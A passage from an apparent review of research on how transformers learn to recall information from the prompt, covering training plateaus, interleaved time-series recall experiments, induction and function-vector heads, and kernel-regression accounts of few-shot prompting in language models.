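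A larger share of bursty sequences improved recall from the prompt and weakened recall from the weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did giving each character several possible labels or using more varied drawings of it. These changes either make the labels harder to memorize or make the prompt more useful. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the effect of bursts to a shorter plateau, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursts act like a shorter prompt. More simply, bursts also make the prompt more likely to contain the answer. Without them, when all 1,600 characters are equally common, the queried one appears among eight random ones only about 0.5% of the time.

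Most of the models in these experiments were good at only one kind of recall. The exception was a transformer trained on a skewed distribution like that of words in a language, where a few items are very common and most are rare. It memorized the common characters and could still look up the labels of new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn to look up labels.

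In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects in a network with two single-head attention layers and a small classifier on top. The experiments used random vectors instead of images, with 32 possible labels and eight pairs in each prompt. Before the sudden improvement, accuracy rose slowly as the network learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 1/32 to 1/8.

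This crude strategy turned out to matter for what followed. In a reduced model with one number for each attention layer and one for the classifier, only the classifier's number has a gradient at the start. For $L$ possible labels and $N$ pairs with different labels, its size is

$$\frac{L - N}{L(2N+1)}$$

which is 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. If every prompt contains all the labels, guessing a label from the prompt gains nothing and the gradient is zero. Reddy tested this case with eight labels and eight pairs in a simplified network, and only two of six runs learned to recall. The partial solution thus has the same function as the prediction weight in the toy regression model, since it gives attention a gradient to follow.

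Reddy also suggests that memorization and lookup develop independently and at different speeds, and that whichever lowers the loss first leaves little error for the other to learn from. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* supports this with theory and with experiments on a small transformer, whose memorizing and generalizing parts were largely independent. On this view, a network can come to rely on the prompt even if it has enough capacity to memorize the training data. Some of Chan and colleagues' models relied on the prompt at first and later shifted toward their weights, but Reddy's smaller networks did not.

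### Supplying the attention pattern

If the plateau in training comes from having to learn where to attend, giving the network the correct attention pattern should remove it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 computed ones. Each computed bit is the parity of three random bits (whether their sum is odd or even), and the positions of those three bits are the same in every sequence. A one-layer transformer learned the task in jumps, and each jump came when its attention heads found the three inputs for another computed bit. When they added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the loss fell smoothly and almost at once. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyzes a related case, in which several earlier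 positions matter to different degrees and the heads learn them in stages.

The parity task also shows that sparser patterns don't always take longer to learn. Transformers could learn the task when each output depended on very few bits or on almost all of them. Patterns in between became harder as the number of bits grew, and with 32 bits the models failed to learn them. In the toy regression model, a little more attention to the right token lowers the loss immediately. But the parity of several random bits is independent of any subset that leaves some of them out, so finding only some of the right inputs doesn't lower the loss.

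Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. The ability to repeat an earlier sequence appeared at very different times in models that differed only in their random start. All the models with at least 160 million parameters acquired it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models tended to acquire it earlier. The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier network must therefore have been nearly ready to use the right attention pattern, as in the toy model, where the prediction weight grows first. The test somewhat favors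 this conclusion, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

The timing in larger models depends on the training data and the architecture. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters. Induction circuits reached their final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in the two models trained on DCLM, a web collection, and after about 6 billion in the model trained on the Pile, an older and more mixed collection. Another common attention pattern, in which heads give most of their weight to the first token, took 10 to 20 times as long to develop in the DCLM models. It appeared suddenly in one of them and gradually in the other, despite the same training data.

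## Recalling a time series and continuing it

Daniels and colleagues trained transformers on a task in which the model uses one lookup for many predictions, rather than for just one as in most of the tasks so far. The prompt contains segments of several time series, and when a series returns after an interruption, the model has to predict each of its next values in turn. The networks learned to predict the later values of a returning series long before they learned to predict the first value after its return.

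### Interleaved series

Each value in a series is a vector with five entries. Each series has its own hidden orthogonal matrix $U$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and every value follows from the one before it:

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

There is no noise. The entries of the starting value are Gaussian with variance 1/5, so its squared length is 1 on average.

In two dimensions, the values can be points on a circle, written as angles. Suppose that series A moves by 90° at each step and series B by 30°:

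A: 0°, 90°, 180°;  B: 10°, 40°, 70°;  A: ?

The answer, 270°, does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to find the A segment, work out its rule and apply that rule to the segment's last value.

Daniels and colleagues build each training prompt in four steps:

1. They draw a number $N$ between 1 and 25, with probability proportional to $N^{-1.5}$. About 45% of prompts therefore contain only one series.
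2. They pick $N$ series from a library of 40,000 and give each a random pair of labels for that prompt, one that opens its segments and one that closes them.
3. They cut the prompt, which has 251 positions, at random places. The average number of cuts is $2N$.
4. They fill each segment with one of the $N$ series, chosen at random. A series that has appeared before continues where it stopped.

The training loss is the squared error of the predicted values and ignores the positions where a label comes next.

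The main model is a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 2.42 million parameters. Its prompts are new at every training step but are all built from the same library, and late in training the model starts to overfit to that library. Daniels and colleagues therefore take their final results from the checkpoint after 62.5 million training prompts, when the error on new series stopped falling. A larger model, with 10.7 million parameters, reached a lower error on the training series than is possible from the prompt alone, so it must have stored some of the library in its weights.

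### The best possible prediction

Six values of a series form five pairs of neighbors, and these are enough to solve for the matrix:

$$U = [x_1\; x_2\; x_3\; x_4\; x_5]\,[x_0\; x_1\; x_2\; x_3\; x_4]^{-1}$$

With fewer pairs, the baseline uses the pseudoinverse instead of the inverse. This keeps what the pairs determine about $U$ and sets the rest to zero. No other predictor has a lower expected squared error, because the unknown part of a uniformly random orthogonal matrix is equally likely to take any value or its negative, and so averages to zero. For the first seven values of a new series, the expected errors are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

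If a series returns after the prompt has shown at least six of its values, a predictor that uses the label can get every further value exactly right, including the first one after the return.

To measure recall, Daniels and colleagues use a "needle in a haystack" test. The haystack consists of 1 to 19 series that were not in the library, each with ten values. The opening label of one series, the needle, then appears again, followed by the next ten values of that series. In the main results, the needle is always the first series in the haystack. The test covers 50 combinations of series, each with 1,000 sets of starting values, and the reported errors are medians.

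### The order in which abilities appear

The model gradually learned to predict the first series in a prompt. By the final checkpoint, its errors on the second to seventh values closely matched the baseline, and its error at the end of a long uninterrupted series was about 0.0002.

The model learned separately to start afresh on a second or third series. Early in training, its errors were much higher in the third segment than in the first because the earlier segments interfered. This changed quickly at around 2 million training prompts, and by 4 million the model restarted well.

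Predictions of the first value after a returning label took far longer to improve. Their error stayed high until about 15 million prompts when the haystack contained one series, and until about 25 million when it contained five, then dropped sharply. Predictions of the later values improved much earlier. At 20 million prompts, the error on the second value was about 0.02 with two series in the haystack, while the error on the first value with five series had not improved.

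This order is surprising because the second value should be no harder to predict than the first. The label identifies the series in both cases, and for the second value the model also has the first as input. The difference between one series and five is easier to understand, because with one series the model only has to detect that the label isn't new, whereas with five it has to choose among them.

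At the final checkpoint, the error on the first value was about 0.015 for every haystack size. The errors on later values grew with the number of series, so the model did not use the label as well for them as for the first. The model also predicted the first value better when the needle was early in the prompt, but predicted the second slightly better when the needle was last. The main results therefore show recall of the first value under favorable conditions.

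Daniels and colleagues repeated the training with models of 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Larger models acquired recall after fewer prompts, though the models also differed in learning rate and batch size. The transitions lined up better when plotted against the error on held-out prompts. At every size, predictions of the second value began to improve when the overall error was slightly more than 0.1, and predictions of the first value improved later, at about 0.065. They also trained models on constant series, where $U$ leaves every value unchanged and the model only has to copy the first value. Recall appeared suddenly there too, so the need to work out and apply a matrix cannot be the only cause of the sudden transition.

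### Two ways to resume a series

There are two obvious ways to solve the task. In recall by label, the model finds the earlier segment with the same label and continues it. In inference from the values, it ignores the labels and checks which series the latest value fits. Without noise, one value is enough to identify the series. If 270° appears after the two segments in the circle example, it must belong to A, because B would have continued with 100°.

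A model predicting the first value after a series returns has no new values from which to infer which series it is. If all $N$ series in the haystack are equally likely to return, the best prediction without the label is the average of their continuations, which has an expected error of $1 - 1/N$, or 0.8 for five series.

Daniels and colleagues separated the two explanations with four kinds of prompt that do not occur in training. In terms of the circle example, they look like this:

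| Test | Final label | Values that follow | Second value predicted from the label | Second value predicted from the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | B | 270°, 0° (continuing A) | 300° | 0° |
| Synchronized series | A | 270°, 0° (continuing A) | 0° | 0° or 300° |
| Unseen label | C | 270°, 0° (continuing A) | Unknown, since C is new | 0° |
| Seen label on a new series | A | 25°, 85° (a new series) | 115° | Unknown, since 25° fits neither A nor B |

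For the synchronized test, B's earlier values become 180°, 210° and 240°, so that both series continue with 270°.

When the prompt gave the wrong label, the error on the first value rose sharply at the stage of training when it normally falls. The model had learned to follow the label, which now pointed to the wrong series. Predicting the wrong series has an expected error of 2, twice that of always predicting zero. The errors on the later values were almost the same as with the correct label. With two series, the error on the second value after 20 million prompts was again about 0.02. So the model uses the label to recall the first value, but infers the later values from the ones before them.

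**Synchronized series.** In this test, the first value after the label fits every series in the haystack, so only the label indicates which second value is correct. With two series, the error on the second value stayed near 1 throughout training, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test. The model did not use the label to predict this value. It also made poor use of the values, since averaging the two possible continuations would have given an expected error of 0.5. The third value also remained much harder to predict than usual, even though the first two values together identify the series.

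The first value became predictable in this test at the usual late stage. Daniels and colleagues count this as evidence for recall by label, but the evidence is weak because all series have the same continuation, so a model could predict it without the label. The timing is more informative, because a model that averaged the possible continuations would have succeeded on this test as soon as it could continue each series. The model was therefore apparently not averaging them earlier in training.

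Two random series practically never reach the same value in training, so training did not reward the model for using the label to predict a second value. The test therefore shows what this model came to rely on rather than what a transformer could learn.

**Unseen label.** The final label is new, but the values continue a series from the haystack. The error on the first value stayed near 1, as expected, because zero is the best guess for a new series. For the later values, the model ignored the label and continued the old series correctly until about 30 million prompts. Then, soon after recall by label appeared, the errors on the second and third values rose abruptly, as if the model were partly treating the series as new. Labels therefore affect the predictions of later values, which rules out the explanation that the model infers the series from the values alone.

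One test pairs the label of the first series with values from a series that the prompt has not shown before. Apart from the first value, the model predicted this series as well as it did with a new label. It detected from the values that the series matched nothing in the haystack.

The last two results look inconsistent. A new label could make the model start afresh on an old series, but an old label didn't stop it from starting afresh on a new one. One possible explanation is that the values of a new series fit no earlier segment, so the model has nothing to continue even when the label is old. When an old series has a new label, the values match an earlier segment but the label suggests a new series, because in training a new label always meant one.

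The abstract of an earlier version, *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics*, describes two mechanisms. The later version describes at least two, which fits these tests better. Daniels and colleagues conjecture that transformers in general start a task with one mechanism and continue it with another. They report a similar gap between first and second tokens in OLMo-2, a language model.

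### Separate circuits

If the network predicts the first and second values through different mechanisms, it might also use different connections for each. Daniels and colleagues looked for these connections with a modified form of edge pruning, a method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). Edge pruning treats the network as a graph whose edges carry information between components such as attention heads. Each edge gets an adjustable gate, and an optimizer closes as many gates as it can while keeping the error low. At the end, each gate is set fully open or fully closed.

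They ran the procedure once for each of the two values, with five series in the haystack:

| Network | Edges | Squared error, first value | Squared error, second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the first value | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the second value | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits have no edge in common, but two random sets of 200 and 40 edges out of 32,936 would share only 0.24 edges on average, and would share none in almost four cases out of five. The errors are better evidence that the circuits differ, because each circuit still does its own task fairly well and the other badly.

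Pruning also made each circuit five times less accurate than the full model on its own value. The lost accuracy must have come from edges that pruning removed, and the two mechanisms may share some of those edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* warns that a circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation even when it reproduces the outputs perfectly.

The pruning also used data from only one combination of five series, with no separate set for testing the circuits, and Daniels and colleagues recommend using more combinations in future work. If the needle was always the first series, as in their other main tests, a circuit could find it by position without matching labels. This might explain why the circuit for the second value has an error of only 0.32 on the first value, well below the 0.8 for averaging five continuations. The pruned model also came from an earlier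 training run, whose orthogonal matrices were not uniformly distributed. The circuits therefore support the idea of separate mechanisms, but less strongly than the misdirection tests do.

### Why recall by label comes late

Daniels and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between two methods of identifying the current series. At most positions in a prompt, the model can use either the label or the preceding values, and training strengthens any method that lowers the average error. Inference from the values works almost everywhere, so it improves first and, as in Reddy's account of memorization and lookup, leaves little error to drive learning of the other method. Only the first value after a returning label still requires the label. By the time the model learns to use the label there, it already has a mechanism for predicting the later values, and further training changes that mechanism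 little.

This is plausible because, once the error on the second value is down to 0.02, better use of the label can lower it by at most 0.02, while the error on the first value has barely fallen. A prompt with five series has 11 segments on average, and only about six of its roughly 230 values come right after a returning label. If the values gave no hint of which series they belonged to, using the label would reduce the error throughout the segment, instead of on only one of its twenty or so values.

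*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a similar problem. The prompt lists the connections of a graph in which several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal. During training it is shown the correct path up to each step, so it can find every point after the first by looking up the one connection that continues from the previous point. Only the first point requires it to know which path reaches the goal. The model learns the lookup but never learns to choose the first point. In the time-series task, the model does learn to predict the first value, but late. A likely reason for the difference is that matching a label takes one comparison, while choosing the right path requires following it to its end.

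*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that a network can find the first point when it has memorized the graph in its weights, so an easy method for the later steps does not always prevent the network from learning the first. The paper warns against applying conclusions from this setting to one where the graph is given in the prompt, or the reverse.

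The delay could also have explanations that don't involve competition. Recall by label may have a long training plateau of its own, like copying tasks that require two attention patterns, each of which gets little training signal until the other has formed. Predicting the later values can build on the ability to continue a series, which the model is trained on at nearly every position. The training signal for the first value is also noisy. In the average prompt with five series, about five segments begin a new series, whose first value is unpredictable, and a model that cannot yet tell old labels from new ones cannot separate these cases from the predictable ones.

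Daniels and colleagues did not vary the training to decide between these explanations. One test would be to include many synchronized series, so that the values often fail to identify the series. If competition causes the delay, recall by label should then appear sooner. Giving the first values more weight in the loss would test whether their rarity causes the delay, although a shorter delay would also be compatible with competition.

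In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give independent evidence that mechanisms can compete in this way. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can solve this task by estimating the transition probabilities from the prompt, which also works for new chains, or by identifying which training chain produced the prompt and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights.

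These two solutions used different circuits, and the number of chains determined which one appeared. With few chains, the network memorized them. Above a certain number, it first learned to estimate from the prompt, and Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between the circuits. Just above the threshold, the network later switched to memorization. Here one mechanism replaces another for the whole task, whereas in the time-series task two mechanisms operate together on different values.

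### Related work from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the interleaved experiment yet, but several papers from 2026 study parts of it. Vlǎdǎrean, Zhang and Sra (2026) consider a single noisy series in *On learning linear dynamical systems in context with attention layers*. They show that the best single layer of linear attention is equivalent to one step of gradient descent for predicting each value from the previous one.

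*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is about starting afresh. In one experiment, each prompt contains 30 examples. They follow one linear function until somewhere between the 10th and the 20th example, then a different function, and no label marks the change. The ideal predictor fits a separate regression for every possible change point and averages the results, giving more weight to the change points that fit the data better. Trained transformers came close to this ideal.

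Dudley and colleagues also construct a transformer that does the same thing. It keeps running sums over the examples and subtracts the sum up to each possible change, which leaves only the examples after it. The construction needs one attention head for each possible time of change, but a single head is enough if the time is known. An opening label in the interleaved task supplies this information. The trained transformers worked without this information, consistent with the test in which an old label did not prevent a fresh start. However, models that weren't given the time of the change made larger errors even before it happened. No earlier function returns in these prompts, so the experiments don't test recall.

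*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) shares one author with the interleaved study and extends it to control. A transformer receives up to 50 time steps of a physical system moving freely and then has to steer it. In one task, it pushes a cart so that a pole attached to it swings up and stays balanced, without being given the masses or the length of the pole. It succeeded with 86% of new systems in the training range. A fixed controller designed for average masses and lengths succeeded with 78%, so most of this success does not require learning from the prompt. On lighter and shorter poles outside the training range, the fixed controller always failed, while the transformer, given enough time steps, did better than within the range.

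As in the time-series task, the stage of training mattered. One observed time step cannot determine three unknown quantities. Given only one, an early checkpoint stabilized no systems, but a later one stabilized some. Smith and colleagues conclude that the later model had memorized a default way of steering. Each of their prompts contains a single system with no labels, so their experiments don't test whether starting and continuing use different mechanisms.

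## What the tasks show about language models

The recall tasks correctly predicted that language models with a fixed-size memory would be worse than transformers at finding facts in a passage. Predictions about how a transformer recalls are harder to check on ordinary text, so most tests use few-shot prompts, which contain a few worked examples followed by a new case.

### Starting and continuing a translation

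In the time-series task of Daniels and colleagues, the network learned to continue a returning series long before it learned to resume one from its label. They looked for the same gap in OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. The model had to translate from Spanish to English. (Their text gives the opposite direction, but their sample prompts run this way.) Each prompt contained two translated sentences and a third one to translate. The label "X:" preceded each Spanish sentence and "Y:" each English one, so the model had to work out from the examples that an English translation should follow "Y:".

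Daniels and colleagues scored the first and second tokens of the translation separately. First-token accuracy was lower at first and then jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while second-token accuracy rose more gradually. When they replaced the arbitrary labels with "Spanish:" and "English:", first-token accuracy rose enough to close the gap. The early checkpoints could therefore start a translation when the labels named the languages, but they could not identify the task from two examples alone.

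The meaningful labels also rule out the simpler explanation that the first English word is harder to guess because Spanish often omits the subject. A translation of "Inició" could begin with "It", "He" or "She" whichever pair of labels is used, but the gap appears with only one pair.

Each point in the results comes from testing one checkpoint on 100 prompts, so at an accuracy of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. That is precise enough to establish a large gap that persists over many checkpoints, but not to show exactly when the jump happened. The results also come from only one training run, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of such jumps can differ widely between models with different random starts.

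It is less clear that the gap reflects two mechanisms. In the time-series task, the label alone determined both the first and the second value. In the translation task, if the model was given the correct first token, that token is an extra clue to the second. A sentence that starts with "They" is clearly in English, whatever "Y:" means, so a single mechanism that gathers evidence about the task would also do better on the second token. The test also resembles a haystack with a single series, because each prompt contains only one task and the model has nothing to choose between.

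In a further test, the final label was "Z:", which had not appeared in the prompt. Second-token accuracy was unaffected, but first-token accuracy varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint. Daniels and colleagues did not expect this variation and do not explain it. They count the second-token result as a match with the time-series task, but it matches only the earlier part of that training run. Later in the run, a new label disrupted the network's predictions of the second and third values as well.

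### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small models, these heads formed at the same stage of training as the models began to predict late tokens much better than early ones. Removing the heads reduced this gap.

The advantage is a difference between two losses, so it can grow when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.5 and 2.9. The advantage grows from 0.4 to 0.6, although both predictions are worse. Olsson and colleagues saw this happen when they removed most of the other heads. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text, so a model that becomes worse at using general knowledge gains more from the earlier text.

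Another candidate is the function vector, which Todd et al. and Hendel et al. described independently in 2023. It is a compact summary of a task, such as "name the capital", that certain attention heads produce when they process the examples in a prompt. If researchers add this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt without examples, the model still performs the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

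1. For the induction score, the model reads 50 random tokens twice. The score measures how much attention each repeated token gives to the token that followed it the first time.
2. For the function-vector score, the model reads ten examples whose answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. The researchers then replace the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

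The top 2% of heads on one score were mostly different from the top 2% on the other. The two sets did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related, since in most models the top heads on one score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

That correlation affects any experiment that removes heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the experiment but spared any head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. When they removed function-vector heads, they likewise spared those in the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks. The accuracy test covered 19 tasks, with 100 prompts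 per task and ten examples per prompt.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the advantage of late tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | A substantial drop | The smaller effect in those models |

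The gap in few-shot accuracy widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the function-vector score measures a head's usefulness more directly than the induction score does. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the removal experiment measures. The induction score depends on a head's attention pattern on random tokens, whether or not the model uses the result. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, so the result is not specific to the tasks that selected the heads, but this doesn't remove the difference between the scores.

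Induction heads may also matter more during training than in the finished model. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they call this speculation, and removing heads from a finished model cannot test it.

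*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a similar design in models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, trained under four regimes. It silences the 2% most induction-like heads in each layer and compares the effect with that of silencing the same number of random heads. Because the two scores are correlated, a larger drop in performance from silencing the induction-like heads would not by itself show that the model uses induction.

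Under the copying form of associative recall, induction heads should matter most when the answer is in the prompt. One such case is binding, which means keeping track of which items in a text belong together. For example, if a text says that Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo, a model asked where Ben lives must retrieve the city paired with Ben. Four of the 19 test tasks are binding tasks from earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, and a result averaged over all 19 may not hold for those four.

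A correct answer also doesn't show which cue the model used. The model could match the name, as in associative recall, or it could use Ben's position as the second person mentioned and return the second city. It could also combine the two cues, as the time-series network combined labels with values. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment has to make the cues point to different answers, as Daniels and colleagues did with their wrong labels.

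### A weighted vote of the examples

If a language model answers by averaging the labels in its prompt, weighted by similarity, as softmax attention does in nearest-neighbor prediction, its answers should be predictable from its attention weights. Han, Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023). The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*.

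One theoretical argument models text as the output of a random process with hidden states, in which each task corresponds to a different starting state. As the number of examples grows, the ideal prediction approaches an average of the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Some error remains however many examples there are, and it is larger for tasks whose text differs more from the training text.

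Han and colleagues gave GPT-J labeled examples and a new text to classify. On average, when the model answered, its attention was concentrated on the last few tokens of the new text, the first tokens of the prompt, and the labels of the examples. For each attention head separately, they then took a weighted vote over the examples' labels, weighting each example by the highest attention that the head gave to any of its tokens.

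Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.10 to a positive movie review and weights of 0.06 and 0.05 to two negative ones. The weights on the negative reviews add up to 0.11, so the vote goes to "negative" even though the positive review gets the most attention. The procedure therefore tests whether the model takes a weighted average over several examples. A model that recalled only the most similar example would sometimes answer differently.

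GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so there were 448 possible votes. The table gives the agreement between the vote and the model's own answer, along with the model's accuracy:

| Task | Agreement, best head for that task | Agreement, best head overall | Accuracy of GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| Movie reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 83.6% | 71.4% | 67.1% |
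| Hateful tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 54.2% |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2% | 64.2% | 51.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 62.8% | 62.2% | 38.3% |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher agreement of 89.2% for SST-2. The best heads for that task were in the middle layers, around 16 to 21, which is consistent with earlier layers preparing the comparison and later ones passing on the result.

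These figures are easy to overrate. If the same prompts are used to select and test the best of 448 heads, that head will look good partly by luck. All the tasks except MNLI also have only two possible answers, so the model and the vote can often agree by chance. If both favored the same label and each gave it 85% of the time, independently of the other, they would agree in 74.5% of cases. Agreement on the tweets is about that high, and the model's accuracy there was close to 50%, so that result needs to be compared with this kind of baseline. The paper's 97.4% score on MNLI for a weighted vote based on one head's features looks like an error, since GPT-J itself scores 38.3%.

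Han and colleagues also asked what kind of similarity the attention weights measure. They gave the model each text on its own and counted two texts as similar if the model's next-token predictions for them were similar. This similarity correlated modestly with the attention weights, and the correlation was highest in roughly the same heads whose votes matched the model's answers. They could also use linear fits to recover the model's prediction for an example from the keys, and the example's label from the values.

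If this is right, the model uses its stored knowledge to solve much of the task before it recalls anything from the prompt. To match a new negative review with earlier negative ones, the model must already have detected that all of them are negative. The examples then show which word to use for negative reviews. A network also had to learn what counts as similar in the regression tasks with a few relevant directions, but in a language model this learned similarity may contain most of the answer.

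Han and colleagues acknowledge that two known facts about few-shot prompts don't fit a weighted vote. Changing the order of the examples can change a model's answers, although order doesn't affect a vote. Models also often do well when the labels in the examples are random, which should make a vote useless. The experiment measured the attention weights without changing them, so it cannot show that the model's answer depends on the heads whose votes agree with that answer.

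A related study shows that a vote can be sufficient for tabular data. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of a transformer for tabular data with an explicit weighted average of the labels. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing models of this type.

### When the answer is not in the prompt

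The prompt "gato → cat, perro → dog, pez →" does not contain the right answer, "fish", so a model cannot produce it by finding and copying part of the prompt or by taking a weighted vote between "cat" and "dog". Many few-shot prompts likewise require the model to perform the task shown in the examples on a case they don't cover. Recall of one example therefore cannot fully explain in-context learning.

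Defenders of the recall account can reply that the model recalls the task. On this view, the examples together serve as the cue, and the model retrieves something like a function vector for "translate into English", which it then applies to "pez". Yin and Steinhardt's results support this reply, because few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the heads that carry such vectors. The random-label result also fits, because examples with random labels still show what kind of text to expect and which answers are allowed, even if they no longer show which answer goes with which text.

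Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, turn this idea into a memory model. They extend the Hopfield network with a second input, the context, which favors some stored patterns before the query selects one. In the version they fit to a language model, pattern $\zeta_\mu$ gets the score

$$r_\mu = \langle \zeta_\mu, q\rangle + \lambda\,\langle \zeta_\mu, c\rangle$$

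where $q$ is the query, $c$ is the context and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the context. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that, without context, the word "the" has a score of 6, "positive" has 2 and "negative" has 1.5. If the context adds 5 to each of the two labels and nothing to "the", the scores become 6, 7 and 6.5. The context has brought the two labels to the front, and the query decides between them.

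Their theory also gives the lead that a pattern needs. With $N$ patterns and a softmax that multiplies scores by $\beta$, the target gets a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if its score exceeds all others by

$$\frac1\beta \ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(N-1)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 1,000 patterns, $\beta = 1$ and a probability of 95%, the required lead is 9.9. A query that gives the target a lead of 4 is far too weak on its own. If the context adds a lead of 3, weighted by $\lambda = 2$, the total lead is $4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, which is enough.

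To test the model on Llama-3-8B, Choraria and colleagues took the stored patterns to be the vectors that Llama uses to score each token in its vocabulary as a possible output. The query was Llama's internal state for a prompt without examples. For the context, they took the difference between the internal states with and without examples and averaged it over many queries.

On SST-2, the sum of query and context reached up to about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the model when it processed the examples normally. Because the context vector is an average over queries, it contains no information about which example most resembles the current query. The sum therefore reproduces most of the model's performance on this task without recalling any particular example. The remaining gap of about nine percentage points could come from such recall, or from something else that the averaging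 and simple addition leave out.

The 86% is the best result from a search over layers, values of $\lambda$ and numbers of examples, so it is somewhat optimistic. Accuracy was much lower on AG-News, which has four topics, and TREC, which has six question types. Ordinary few-shot accuracy was also lower on these datasets, and the sum recovered only part of it.

Choraria and colleagues also tracked how many vocabulary tokens still had substantial probability from layer to layer. The probability stayed spread over many tokens when the prompt had no examples, but adding examples concentrated it on the possible labels in the later layers. In a test with factual prompts such as "the capital of France is", correct examples in the context raised the probability of the right answer, while deliberately wrong ones shifted probability to competing answers.

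These results support the idea that examples narrow the options, but they are weaker evidence for this particular memory model. The memory model's distinctive parts are a competition between similar patterns and a feedback loop from retrieval to context, and Choraria and colleagues dropped both to fit it to Llama-3. Earlier work on function vectors had already shown that the remaining step, adding a task vector, is effective. A language model also always scores a possible next token by comparing its internal state with that token's vector. If this counts as retrieval from memory, then so does every prediction a language model makes, with or without examples in the prompt.

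The reply defends the recall account by changing it. In the recall-and-predict tasks, the model must find the relevant part of the prompt and ignore the rest, whereas in a few-shot prompt all the examples are usually relevant and the model retrieves something from its weights. Few-shot prompting is therefore closer to the Markov-chain experiment of Gibson and colleagues, in which some networks used the whole prompt to identify a training chain and then recalled its probabilities. The results on finding one informative token among many, including the advantage of softmax attention, may not apply to few-shot prompts.

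### Examples that identify a stored fact

Some prompts require a model to combine information in the prompt with facts it learned in training. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a model has to infer from the examples that the arrow stands for country of origin, and then recall Curie's. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-context factual recall and analyzes it in a small transformer.

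The model's stored facts are triplets of a subject, a relation and an answer. For example, Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston, Bob was born in Chicago and worked in San Francisco, and Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York. In the prompt "Alice → New York, Bob → Chicago, Jack → ?", the relation is birthplace, so the answer is Boston. Identifying the relation requires both the person and the city, since New York is Alice's birthplace but Jack's workplace.

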